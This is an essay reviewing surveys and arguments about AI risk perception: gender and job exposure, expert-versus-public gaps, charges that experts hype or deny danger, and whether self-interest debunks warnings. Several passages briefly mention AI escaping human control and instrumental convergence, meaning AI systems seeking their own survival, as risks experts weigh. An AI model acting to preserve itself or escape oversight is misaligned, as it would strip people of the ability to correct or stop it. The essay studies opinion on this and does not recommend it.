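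These results support risk aversion, but not its simplest version, in which women worry more only because more of them are cautious. If that were right, cautious women and cautious men would worry equally, and they didn't. The lottery question may be too crude, so that the women in the cautious group were more cautious than the men. Or cautious women may have had more reason to expect a bad outcome. The result may also depend on how researchers measure caution, since O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, who measured caution about everyday risks, found that cautious Americans were if anything more favourable to AI.

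The third explanation is that women have different values, such as more concern for other people. In the Clearer Thinking survey, being a woman had a correlation of 0.17 with both concern about AI increasing inequality and concern about autonomous weapons. The correlation with concern about job loss was too weak to report. A woman's job doesn't affect her risk of being killed by an autonomous weapon, so job exposure can't explain the result for weapons. Women also responded especially strongly to the messages about children that Trippenbach and colleagues tested.

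*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) combined concerns about mental health, climate change, privacy and jobs into an index. In every age group, the index predicted how often people used AI better for women than for men. Three of the four concerns have little to do with work. But the study was designed to explain who uses AI, so it can't show where the concerns come from. Lack of familiarity may also contribute. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* reports that 9.6% of women in the European Union pursue computing-related studies, compared with 30.6% of men.

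Risk aversion is the best-supported explanation for economic worry, and values seem more plausible for worries about weapons and inequality. For catastrophe, it is unclear whether there is much of a gender gap to explain. The Clearer Thinking survey found no notable link between gender and concern about superintelligence. In the Turkish survey, women scored slightly higher than men on fear of AI escaping control (3.10 against 2.95 on a five-point scale), and men scored slightly higher on fear of AI replacing workers (2.95 against 2.83). Neither difference remained significant after Uğur and Dursun corrected for multiple comparisons. If both differences are real, they count against general risk aversion as an explanation, because it should make women more fearful of both outcomes.

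### Occupation and catastrophe

No published study seems to have regressed worry about catastrophe on occupational exposure. The closest evidence comes from a YouGov survey of 2,177 Americans in February and March 2026. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, compared with 41% of all adults.

Technology workers' jobs are unusually exposed to AI, and many of these workers also stand to gain from it. If either stake strongly affected worry about catastrophe, these workers might differ from other people. But the two effects could cancel out, and the comparison is rough. The phrase "a technology" includes nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and the group includes former employees as well as receptionists and accountants at technology companies. If 15% of the sample had worked in the industry (a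 hypothetical figure), the margin of error for that group would be about 5 or 6 points, enough to hide a modest gap in either direction.

People with experience of the industry were also more likely to have an opinion. Among them, 51% were not concerned, compared with 45% of all adults, so they were not simply more worried. They were less worried than other people about technology's effects on attention spans (64% against 72%) and physical health (52% against 59%), which suggests that being familiar with technology or liking it reassures them more about everyday harms than about human extinction. Familiarity can also go with more worry, as in 2023, when frequent users of AI were more worried about extinction than non-users.

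Graduates work in jobs that are more exposed to AI, so if exposure had a large effect on worry about catastrophe, graduates should worry more. The Clearer Thinking survey found no notable link between education and concern about superintelligence. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because graduates also differ from other people in ways that could offset it.

A proper test would record each person's exact job title, so that researchers could match it to several exposure scores. It would ask separately about the respondent's own job, jobs in general and human extinction. The extinction question should specify a time frame and ask about probability and worry separately. The test should also record age, children and expected gains from AI, because these are the stakes that differ from person to person.

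The test would also have to deal with the fact that all worries about AI tend to rise together. Suppose that exposure has a correlation of 0.10 with worry about one's own job, and that this worry has a correlation of 0.48 with worry about extinction, the average in the Clearer Thinking survey. If exposure affects worry about extinction only by making people worry about their jobs, its correlation with worry about extinction should be at most about

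0.10 × 0.48 = 0.048

A correlation close to 0.10 would suggest instead that exposure scores were picking up people's general outlook on technology.

A study would need roughly 3,400 workers to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.048 (the required sample is about 7.85 ÷ r²). That is more than eight times the size of the Clearer Thinking sample, but smaller than several existing surveys on AI and jobs. Interviewing the same workers again as AI took over more of their tasks would also help to rule out the possibility that a correlation reflects the kind of people who take exposed jobs, rather than the exposure itself.

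## Whether interest explains what experts say

Someone gains nothing by telling a pollster that AI might end humanity, but an AI researcher or the head of an AI company could gain or lose a good deal, depending on whether the public believes them. Critics have accused experts of seeking profit both by exaggerating the danger and by playing it down.

### Two opposite charges

*AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) makes the best-known version of the charge that people exaggerate the danger of AI. Andreessen co-founded a16z, the venture capital firm that published the essay. He compares the AI debate to the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported because it left them the only sellers. In SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary of his argument, the Baptists of the AI debate are the people who spread a moral panic,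 and the bootleggers are those who take advantage of it.

Andreessen expects the Bootleggers to win rules that protect them from competition. This could work because obeying a rule often costs large and small companies about the same amount. If a safety law cost every AI developer $5 million a year (an invented figure), a company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, and a start-up with sales of $10 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the law even if it thought AI was harmless. Andreessen's precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to rein in the big banks, but he writes that the same banks then grew much larger.

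Alarm might also impress investors, since a product that could overturn civilisation sounds valuable. Andreessen suggests that some people who build AI warn about it to boast about how important their work is. He is harsher about professional AI safety researchers and ethicists: "They are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately." His remaining explanation, that worry about AI has become a cult, concerns group beliefs and has little to do with money.

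The opposite charge is that people who build AI play down the danger because their income and their pride in their work depend on it. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) found in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* that AI researchers saw less risk than American voters did. They wrote that the gap could reflect "structural incentives to dismiss or minimize risks the experts themselves may be causing" or exaggeration by voters, but they could not tell which from their data. Andreessen is open to the same charge, since his firm invests in AI companies that strict rules could hurt.

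Both charges could be true, because they mostly concern different people. If pay shapes what experts believe, industry researchers should see less danger than academics do, and safety researchers should see more than either. But people can also exaggerate in public without believing what they say. Experts can't impress investors or persuade legislators with anonymous survey answers, so if the warnings were only for show, they would give low estimates of the danger in those surveys.

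### Where experts and the public disagree

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, both conducted between August and October 2024. Pew drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
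| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Expect AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

The first four rows fit self-interest, since AI experts have benefited from AI and expect to keep benefiting. The last three rows are harder to explain as denial. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect job losses among truck drivers, and they were at least as worried about misinformation and bias, which embarrass their own field. A majority of experts (56%) also worried more about government regulating AI too little than too much.

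Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the United States. Men and women who speak at the same conferences have broadly similar stakes in AI's success, so self-interest probably doesn't explain most of that gap, though women may more often study topics such as bias.

The October 2023 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covered 18 risks, from loss of privacy to extinction, over the next decade or two. On average, voters thought the risks were likelier and more damaging than AI researchers did. Voters also gave existential risks higher odds and were more eager to slow AI down. But only about 15% of the researchers wanted AI companies to be mainly responsible for managing the risks, compared with about 26% of voters. Most people in both groups preferred international bodies. Researchers who wanted to protect the industry would presumably have trusted it more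 than the voters did.

The samples limit what the comparison can show. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part. Of those who finished, 84% were men, and their average age was 32. They came from all over the world, while the 396 voters were American, averaged 44 years old and included almost as many women as men. Since women tend to worry more about AI, some of the gap between experts and voters may be due to the larger share of men among the experts.

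Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, found a similar gap in Germany. They compared 1,100 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. They contacted about 450 experts, who could pass the invitation on, so the exact response rate is unknown. Each person rated 15 of 71 scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat. On a scale from −100 to +100, experts averaged 19 for risk and 15 for benefit, while the public averaged 35 for risk and −5 for benefit.

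The two groups also weighed risk and benefit differently. Brauner and colleagues used regression to predict how good or bad people thought the scenarios were overall. Among experts, the coefficient was 0.62 for benefit and −0.20 for risk, so benefit counted about three times as much as risk. Among the public, the coefficients were 0.70 and −0.36, so benefit counted about twice as much. An expert and a member of the public could therefore agree on how risky and how useful AI is and still disagree about whether to welcome it.

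Being an expert explains little of the variation between individuals. The study reports an F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, of 26.7 for perceived risk, with 1,217 degrees of freedom (roughly the number of people). The share of variance that expertise accounts for is

26.7 ÷ (26.7 + 1,217) = 0.021

or about 2%. The figure would be higher if the groups were the same size, because experts made up only a tenth of the sample.

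These experts were academics, so pay from an AI company can't be the main reason they were less worried than the public. Their grants and reputations do depend on interest in AI. But if that counts as a stake, so does almost any reason for choosing a subject, and the charge that they are in denial becomes very hard to test.

### Risks from one's own field

Experts in other fields have often been calmer than the public about the risks their own work creates. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Michael Siegrist and others, in which 46 experts saw less risk in nanotechnology than 375 laypeople did. Sjöberg found large differences between experts and the public over nuclear waste, and safety professionals tend to judge industrial plants less emotionally than the public does. The technology students whom O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed only partly fit this pattern, because they were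 keener on AI than the public but equally in favour of regulating it.

The pattern does not hold for every kind of expert. Health experts rate smoking and obesity as more serious risks than the public does. Experts and the public often agree about hurricanes, at least in places hurricanes hit. These experts study dangers they did not create, and they have nothing to gain by calling them small.

The denial charge predicts that contrast, but accuracy could also produce it. Smoking kills a great many people, and nuclear waste has killed very few. Experts who knew the facts would therefore worry more than the public about smoking and less about nuclear waste, whoever paid them. Studies of expert opinion can separate the two explanations only where the size of the danger is known, and nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI will be.

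### What AI researchers say anonymously

Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published in six leading conferences and journals the year before. Of the 18,459 with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered.

In one question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. The median was 10% when the wording specified that people would be unable to control the AI. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more. The answers were anonymous, so the researchers had little reason to exaggerate, which counts against the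 idea that warnings about AI are only a performance.

Industry and academic researchers both gave a median of 5%. If company pay made people dismiss the danger, industry researchers should have given lower figures. This is the best evidence against that charge, though it isn't conclusive. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 1, 5 and 10, so two groups can have the same median even if one is somewhat more worried. "Industry" also covers researchers at companies that only use AI, and people who publish papers may have more in common with academics than with their companies' executives.

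In another question, researchers divided 100% between five possible long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Industry researchers gave a slightly higher median to an "extremely good" outcome than academics did (12.75% against 10%), but both groups gave 5% to an "extremely bad" one. Answers differed more by where researchers had studied than by sector. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave extinction a median probability of 10%, twice the figure for those who took theirs in North America or Europe.

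Sector matters more when the question is about companies. In the Pew Research Center survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. If the two groups were the same size, sector would account for about 4% of the variance in the answers. Loyalty to an employer could explain the gap, but so could inside knowledge, or people who distrust companies may tend to stay at universities.

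Evidence on seniority is more limited. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, neither time in the field nor number of citations made a significant difference to when researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task. These forecasts concern timing, and someone can expect such AI soon without thinking it dangerous. Still, if long careers in AI made people defensive about the technology, they might also have led them to expect powerful AI later, but the survey found no significant effect of this kind.

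Critics suspect the people who run the surveys of self-interest. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and increasingly focuses on AI as a threat to humanity. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement, funded the survey.

The funder could not tell researchers what to answer, but the wording of a question can raise or lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to the size of the danger. The comparison between industry and academia is more reliable, because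 both groups answered the same questions.

### Knowing the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts what they knew and thought about AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10%. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average rating for five of the statements. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

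| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

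Safety researchers' views differed greatly from those of the other groups, as the hype charge predicts. Industry and academic researchers held similar views, and neither group was consistently more dismissive. Industry researchers were more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but less likely to say that AGI is remote or that safety work wastes time.

The percentages and averages that Field reports match groups of only 14 people in industry and seven or eight safety researchers. With groups this small, a gap between industry and academia would need to be about 0.7 points to be reliable, and none in the table is larger than 0.43.

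The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. One of these was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. In the survey, 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well. The correlation between knowing it and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

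Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so worry could explain the knowledge. The most worried group was the most familiar with terms that only safety researchers use, and slightly less familiar with difficult ideas from ordinary machine learning. Field also gave participants one of four texts, chosen at random. One was an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, which was too few to show a reliable effect.

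Grace and colleagues found a similar link with how much thought people had given the subject. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it gave extinction a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. One table in the paper shows a far larger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second putting more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome. That table must contain an error, because if 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median can't be the 5% that the paper reports for the same question. Grace and colleagues warn that people may have thought more about AI's dangers because they were already concerned.

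### How jobs sort people by opinion

People tend to choose jobs that suit their opinions, and this selection could by itself create a large gap in opinion between safety researchers and everyone else. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 machine learning graduates are worried about catastrophe. A quarter of the worried graduates and 1% of the others take jobs in AI safety, and the rest work on products. With these invented numbers, 50 of the 58 safety researchers (86%) are worried, compared with 150 of the 942 people working on products (16%).

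| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety jobs | 50 | 8 | 86% |
| Product jobs | 150 | 792 | 16% |

A survey of these graduates would find a gap of 70 points. Nobody in the example has changed their mind, so it would be wrong to explain the gap by saying that safety researchers are paid to worry (the hype charge) or that product teams are paid not to (the denial charge).

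The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed shows how much people can sort themselves by opinion. Nobody had paid the audience to worry, yet even before the talk its median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was ten times the median AI researchers gave to a very similar question in 2023. Some of the gap has other causes. The Harvard question assumed that companies would go on largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a good deal between the two surveys.

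Surveys can add to this sorting through whom they reach and who responds. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which supported his study. People apply to such a fellowship because they care about the subject, and Field could reach them because he was a fellow too. He also acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only nine worked at companies building the most advanced AI, far too few to compare with the 102 at universities.

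Selection does not rule out an effect of pay. A person could take a safety job because she worries, then keep worrying partly because her colleagues do and her salary depends on the problem being serious. The best way to separate the two effects would be to ask people their views before they take a job and again a few years later. If pay shapes opinion, graduates who join product teams should grow less worried than graduates who started with the same views and went elsewhere.

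The large surveys do not follow individual experts over time. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but each published wave sampled people who had recently published. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes, is designed to question the same experts repeatedly. If it also recorded when they changed employers, it could provide some of the missing evidence.

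### Warnings from inside the companies

Public statements by people at AI companies also test the two charges, because the speakers have something to lose. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have all put the chance of catastrophe at around 10% to 25% in interviews, while their companies continue to develop AI. These statements contradict the denial charge, at least for company leaders.

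The hype charge fits them better. Andreessen points to the mismatch between what such people say and what they do, and advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words". But carrying on is compatible with believing the warning. Suppose a company's leader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that it would be 9% if his company stopped, because its rivals would go on (both figures are invented). By stopping, he would give up a fortune to reduce his own risk of death by one percentage point, and a selfish man might refuse. For humanity as a whole, the same percentage point is worth

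0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

lives on average. Self-interest can therefore explain why leaders keep building AI without implying that they are lying about the danger. Their estimates are also close to the mean of 16.2% that AI researchers gave anonymously, though well above the median.

A leading company's call for everyone to slow down is harder to interpret. The company might fear a catastrophe, or it might want a rule that slows its rivals and keeps it ahead. Slowing down while rivals continue would be better evidence of sincerity, because the company would lose its lead. The details of the rules a company asks for are also evidence, since a company that wants to shut out competitors has no reason to support an exemption for small developers.

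The clearest case of someone giving something up is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and said he was leaving the industry.

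Coxon does not fit Andreessen's description of people paid to be doomers, because his job was to make AI more capable and he gave up the salary. He may have gained attention, which a person can build a career on. But if he still owned shares in either company, bad publicity could only reduce their value.

The charge of denial doesn't apply to him either, and he did not make it against his former colleagues. He said that researchers in these companies see the hazards clearly and carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. By his account, incentives affect what people do far more than what they believe. He called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, but not fake, and he argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such technology.

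The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

The denial charge predicts that an employee of an AI company would not say this. The hype charge has more support, since Hubinger's team matters more if the danger is great, and a reputation for frankness may help Anthropic to recruit. But saying publicly that the company has no plan is unlikely to reassure its customers, and it gives governments a reason to restrict the company. Hubinger has an interest in the company's success and in people taking the danger seriously, and these interests conflict,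 so nobody could have predicted what he would say from his interests alone.

He was already writing about AI systems that might pursue the wrong goals before he joined Anthropic, so his salary there can't have caused the worry, though it may help sustain it. His figure also isn't extraordinary among researchers who don't work on safety. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, at least four in ten AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more, although their estimates covered a century or longer and his covered a decade.

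Resignations like Coxon's also change what a later survey of the company would find. Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are worried about catastrophe and 60 of them resign in protest. The share of worried staff falls from 30% to 240 ÷ 940, or about 26%. A critic comparing the two figures might conclude that working there had made people complacent, when the drop came entirely from the resignations.

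## What the causes of a worry say about its truth

Even if money and status shape what AI safety researchers say, AI could still be as dangerous as they say. A landlord who wants his tenants out may warn them that the building is about to collapse, and he may be right. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to conclude that a belief is false because of where it came from.

A debunking argument claims only that a belief deserves less trust because of what caused it. It works when the cause would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, gives the example of learning that a hypnotist made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. The hypnotist could have done this whatever the capital was, so your belief is no evidence of which city is the capital. If he had chosen Augusta, the actual capital, you would have been right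 by luck.

Even a successful debunking argument only removes a reason for a belief, without giving any reason to believe the opposite. Someone who discounts every warning about AI as self-interested should still judge the risk by the remaining evidence, which may support the view that AI is fairly dangerous.

### Bad causes and good ones

Many causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) starts with the example of someone who believes a friend's new baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. Saying "You just believe that because..." is a criticism only if what follows is a bad reason for the belief.

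White doubts that the criticism has much force of its own. His main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, though both groups knew the same arguments. He suspected that he accepted the distinction because he went to Oxford. White argues that Cohen should be troubled by the fact that equally able people disagree with him, which would be troubling however he came by his view.

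Vavova replies that a belief can be open to doubt even when nobody disagrees with it. If a dictator brainwashed a whole country, everyone in it would agree, but their agreement would be worthless as evidence. In her view, people should worry when they have evidence that they have made a mistake, and disagreement is only one kind of such evidence.

Vavova imagines an experiment in which people watch a short video, read data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then reveal that hidden cues in half the participants' videos pushed them toward a particular reading of the data. A participant can't reason that pet therapy works and so she must have seen the ordinary video, because that relies on the judgement now in doubt. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended similar reasoning, arguing that someone whose upbringing led him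 to a well-supported belief can count himself lucky. Vavova objects that people could then ignore even the discovery that someone had brainwashed them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who saw the ordinary video read such data correctly 90% of the time, and people who saw the hidden cues 50% of the time. A participant with an even chance of having seen either video should put her confidence at

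0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

She should become less sure, but she has no reason to drop the belief altogether.

Vavova's general rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rest on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. A critic breaks this rule by reasoning that the danger from AI is imaginary, so anyone who warns of it must have another motive. He needs separate evidence of bias, such as researchers growing more worried after they take safety jobs. The charge of self-interest is also often wrong about what causes worry among the general public, since the broad kind of work people do barely predicts whether they expect AI to replace them.

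### The unworried have motives too

Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* discusses beliefs that neatly fit the believer's interests. A billionaire concludes that income tax is theft. A socialist politician with close ties to trade unions concludes that protecting American jobs from foreign competition does not hurt the world's poor. Both are sincere and have respectable arguments, but the convenience of their conclusions makes it fairly likely, though not certain, that their interests have biased their reasoning.

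People on both sides of the AI debate may hold convenient beliefs. An investor in AI companies may conclude that the danger is hype, and someone who has always disliked big technology companies may conclude that their latest product threatens everybody. If convenience is a reason to doubt the second belief, it is also a reason to doubt the first.

Worsnip distinguishes wishful thinking, in which people believe something because they want it to be true, from motivated reasoning, in which they believe it because they want to believe it. Hardly anyone wants AI to kill everyone, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation for believing that it will and a better one for believing that it won't. Motivated reasoning can lead to either belief, since a safety researcher may want to believe her work is urgent and an engineer may want to believe his is harmless.

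Bias is hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson 2017) describes an experiment by Kahan and his collaborators that avoided this difficulty by giving people a problem with a known answer. Participants read a table of results from a fictional study and said which conclusion it supported. When the study was about a cream for skin rashes, fewer than half were right, and people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics.

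Other participants read that the study was about gun control and crime. Liberals tended to get the right answer when the data showed that gun control had reduced crime, and conservatives when the data showed that crime had risen. Skill with numbers helped people a great deal when the right answer suited their politics, and little or not at all when it didn't. Since both sides showed this bias, finding it in one side doesn't support the other side's view.

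People are tempted to look for bias only in their opponents. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, asks how often people can rationally keep a belief by calling those who disagree biased. Someone who already doubts AI risk, dismisses worried experts because of their salaries, and trusts reassuring experts without asking about theirs will keep his opinion whatever the experts know.

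### Interest that informs

People with a stake in a question often know more about it than others do. A translator may fear for her job because she watches software do more of it each month, and her stake gives her a reason to find out how good the software is. If it translated badly, she would have less to fear, so her fear depends on the facts in a way that the hypnotised person's belief does not. Anthropic's interviews roughly fit this, because people who got bigger speedups from AI feared replacement more often.

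Self-interest distorts someone's judgment when it changes what they conclude from the same evidence. One way to check for this is to ask what would make the translator less afraid. If the software began making serious errors and she worried just as much, her fear would no longer depend on what she sees.

Her experience also supports some fears better than others. She knows that the software can translate a contract. She knows less about whether her employer will cut staff or instead lower its prices and take on more work, and her experience is almost no evidence about whether AI will escape human control.

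Experts are in the same position with higher stakes. Most people who have seen the newest systems work for the companies that sell them. Ignoring everyone with an interest would mean ignoring most of the people who know the subject, so it makes more sense to ask how much weight each person's warning deserves.

### Weighing a warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an answer. Let *P* be the chance of danger before anyone speaks, *a* the chance that the speaker would warn if the danger were real, and *b* the chance that they would warn if it were not. After a warning, the chance of danger is

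(a × P) ÷ (a × P + b × (1 − P))

Suppose that the danger starts at 10%, and that a neutral speaker would warn with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.2 if it were not. The warning raises the chance to

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 = 0.31

The table compares three speakers. All the probabilities of warning are invented for illustration.

| Speaker | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Ratio | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
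|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| Gains from warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Pays for warning | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 | 53% | 6% |

A warning's value as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. The speaker who stands to lose by warning is the least likely to warn, but when he does, the danger is slightly more likely than not to be real.

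A warning from someone who gains by it should still raise our estimate of the chance of danger, from 10% to 14%. The estimate would stay at 10% only if the speaker were equally likely to warn whether or not the danger was real, which is the condition a debunking argument must meet to succeed. It would fall below 10% only if the speaker were more likely to warn when there was no danger, and self-interest gives nobody a reason to do that.

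The last column shows how much a speaker's silence should reassure us. When the neutral speaker stays silent, the chance of danger falls to 3%. When the silent speaker would lose by warning, it falls only to 6%, because he might well have kept quiet even if he saw danger. So calm among a company's employees is less reassuring than calm among equally well-informed outsiders.

Much of the argument about experts' motives is about which row the experts belong in. Andreessen would put safety researchers in the second row, and they would presumably put themselves in the first. The people who resigned in 2026 come closest to the third, because they gave up well-paid jobs.

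The third row is also the most sensitive to its assumptions. A large sacrifice shows that a speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and they sometimes resign over dangers that turn out not to exist. If the chance of a false alarm involving such a sacrifice were 0.2 instead of 0.04, the warning would raise the probability of danger to only 18%.

Several warnings are stronger evidence than one only if the speakers reached their judgments at least partly independently. If one neutral warning raised the chance of danger from 10% to 31%, a second, independent one would raise it to 64%. If the second speaker were only repeating the first, the chance would stay at 31%. Two warnings from colleagues who see the same systems and talk every day would put it somewhere in between.

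### Why the charge persuades

People are probably too quick to put others in the second row. In 1998 the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner reported that people overestimate how much self-interest drives others. For example, their participants expected payment to make other people much more willing to give blood, but thought it would matter little to themselves.

Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated two of the studies with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain. They compared participants' estimates of other people's answers with the actual answers. Participants in both countries overestimated the effect of payment on willingness to give blood by nearly 0.6 standard deviations. They overestimated the effect of being a smoker on views about smoking policy by 0.75 and 0.84 standard deviations.

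There is contrary evidence on behaviour. *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022) describes experiments in which Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked people to predict what they and others would do when faced with a moral choice. People predicted others fairly accurately but overestimated their own generosity. The blood donation result might therefore partly reflect people understating their interest in money.

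The smoking result is harder to explain this way because it concerns opinions, which nobody has to act on. Worry about AI is also an opinion, so the smoking result is the closer parallel. Epley and Dunning themselves suggest that people overestimate self-interest more when the consequences are remote, as most of AI's consequences still are.

*The norm of self-interest* (Miller, 2001) argues that Western societies have a norm of self-interest, a shared belief that people do and should act on their material interests. Miller argues that this norm leads people to speak as though they care more about those interests than they do. So a worker who worries mainly about what AI will do to strangers may tell an interviewer that he fears for his own job, because that sounds more credible.

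The norm may also affect who campaigns. Ratner and Miller found that people's interests are a better predictor of their actions than of their opinions, and argued that people without a stake in an issue feel it isn't their place to act. If so, the people who protest about AI will look more self-interested than the much larger number who worry about it.

Ylikoski cites work by Clayton Critcher and Dunning suggesting that people take selfish acts at face value but look for a selfish reason behind generous ones. In *Tainted altruism*, a study of 501 people, observers judged a mixture of charitable and selfish motives more harshly than selfishness alone. A researcher who believes AI is dangerous and earns a living from studying the danger has both kinds of motive, so people may think less of that researcher than of an investor who openly wants to make money.

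Overestimating a speaker's self-interest can lead a listener to underestimate the danger. In the example above, someone who mistakes a neutral speaker for an interested one would put the danger at 14% when it should be 31%.

### Public fear and democratic policy

Governments have to decide how much weight to give public fear when experts think it is exaggerated. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that democracies should respond to "people's values, not to their blunders". He thinks much public fear is a blunder that comes from mental shortcuts, such as judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. People overestimate deaths from tornadoes, which make the news, and underestimate deaths from diabetes. Sunstein would therefore give a large role to experts who compare the costs and benefits of each rule.

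Kahan, Paul Slovic and their collaborators replied in 2006 that fears express values, so if cultural cognition shapes a person's fears, officials who dismiss those fears as irrational are overriding what that person cares about. They added that people would mostly stand by their policy preferences even after learning that their values had biased their reading of the facts.

The philosophers Christiansen and Hallsson object that a fear also involves a factual claim, which can be false whatever values lie behind it. They consider what would follow if people learned the facts about industrial pollution. If egalitarians accepted that a chemical was harmless but still wanted it restricted, only a general hostility to industry could explain that. If people who value hierarchy and free markets accepted that the chemical was dangerous but still opposed any limits, they would be disregarding the health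 of those exposed. Neither preference would deserve more respect because facts could not change it.

They also cite evidence that when researchers reduce people's bias, many do change their policy views. Kahan and Slovic conceded part of the point, writing that if they had seemed to say democracy must respect every culturally grounded fear, however mistaken, "we overstated our position".

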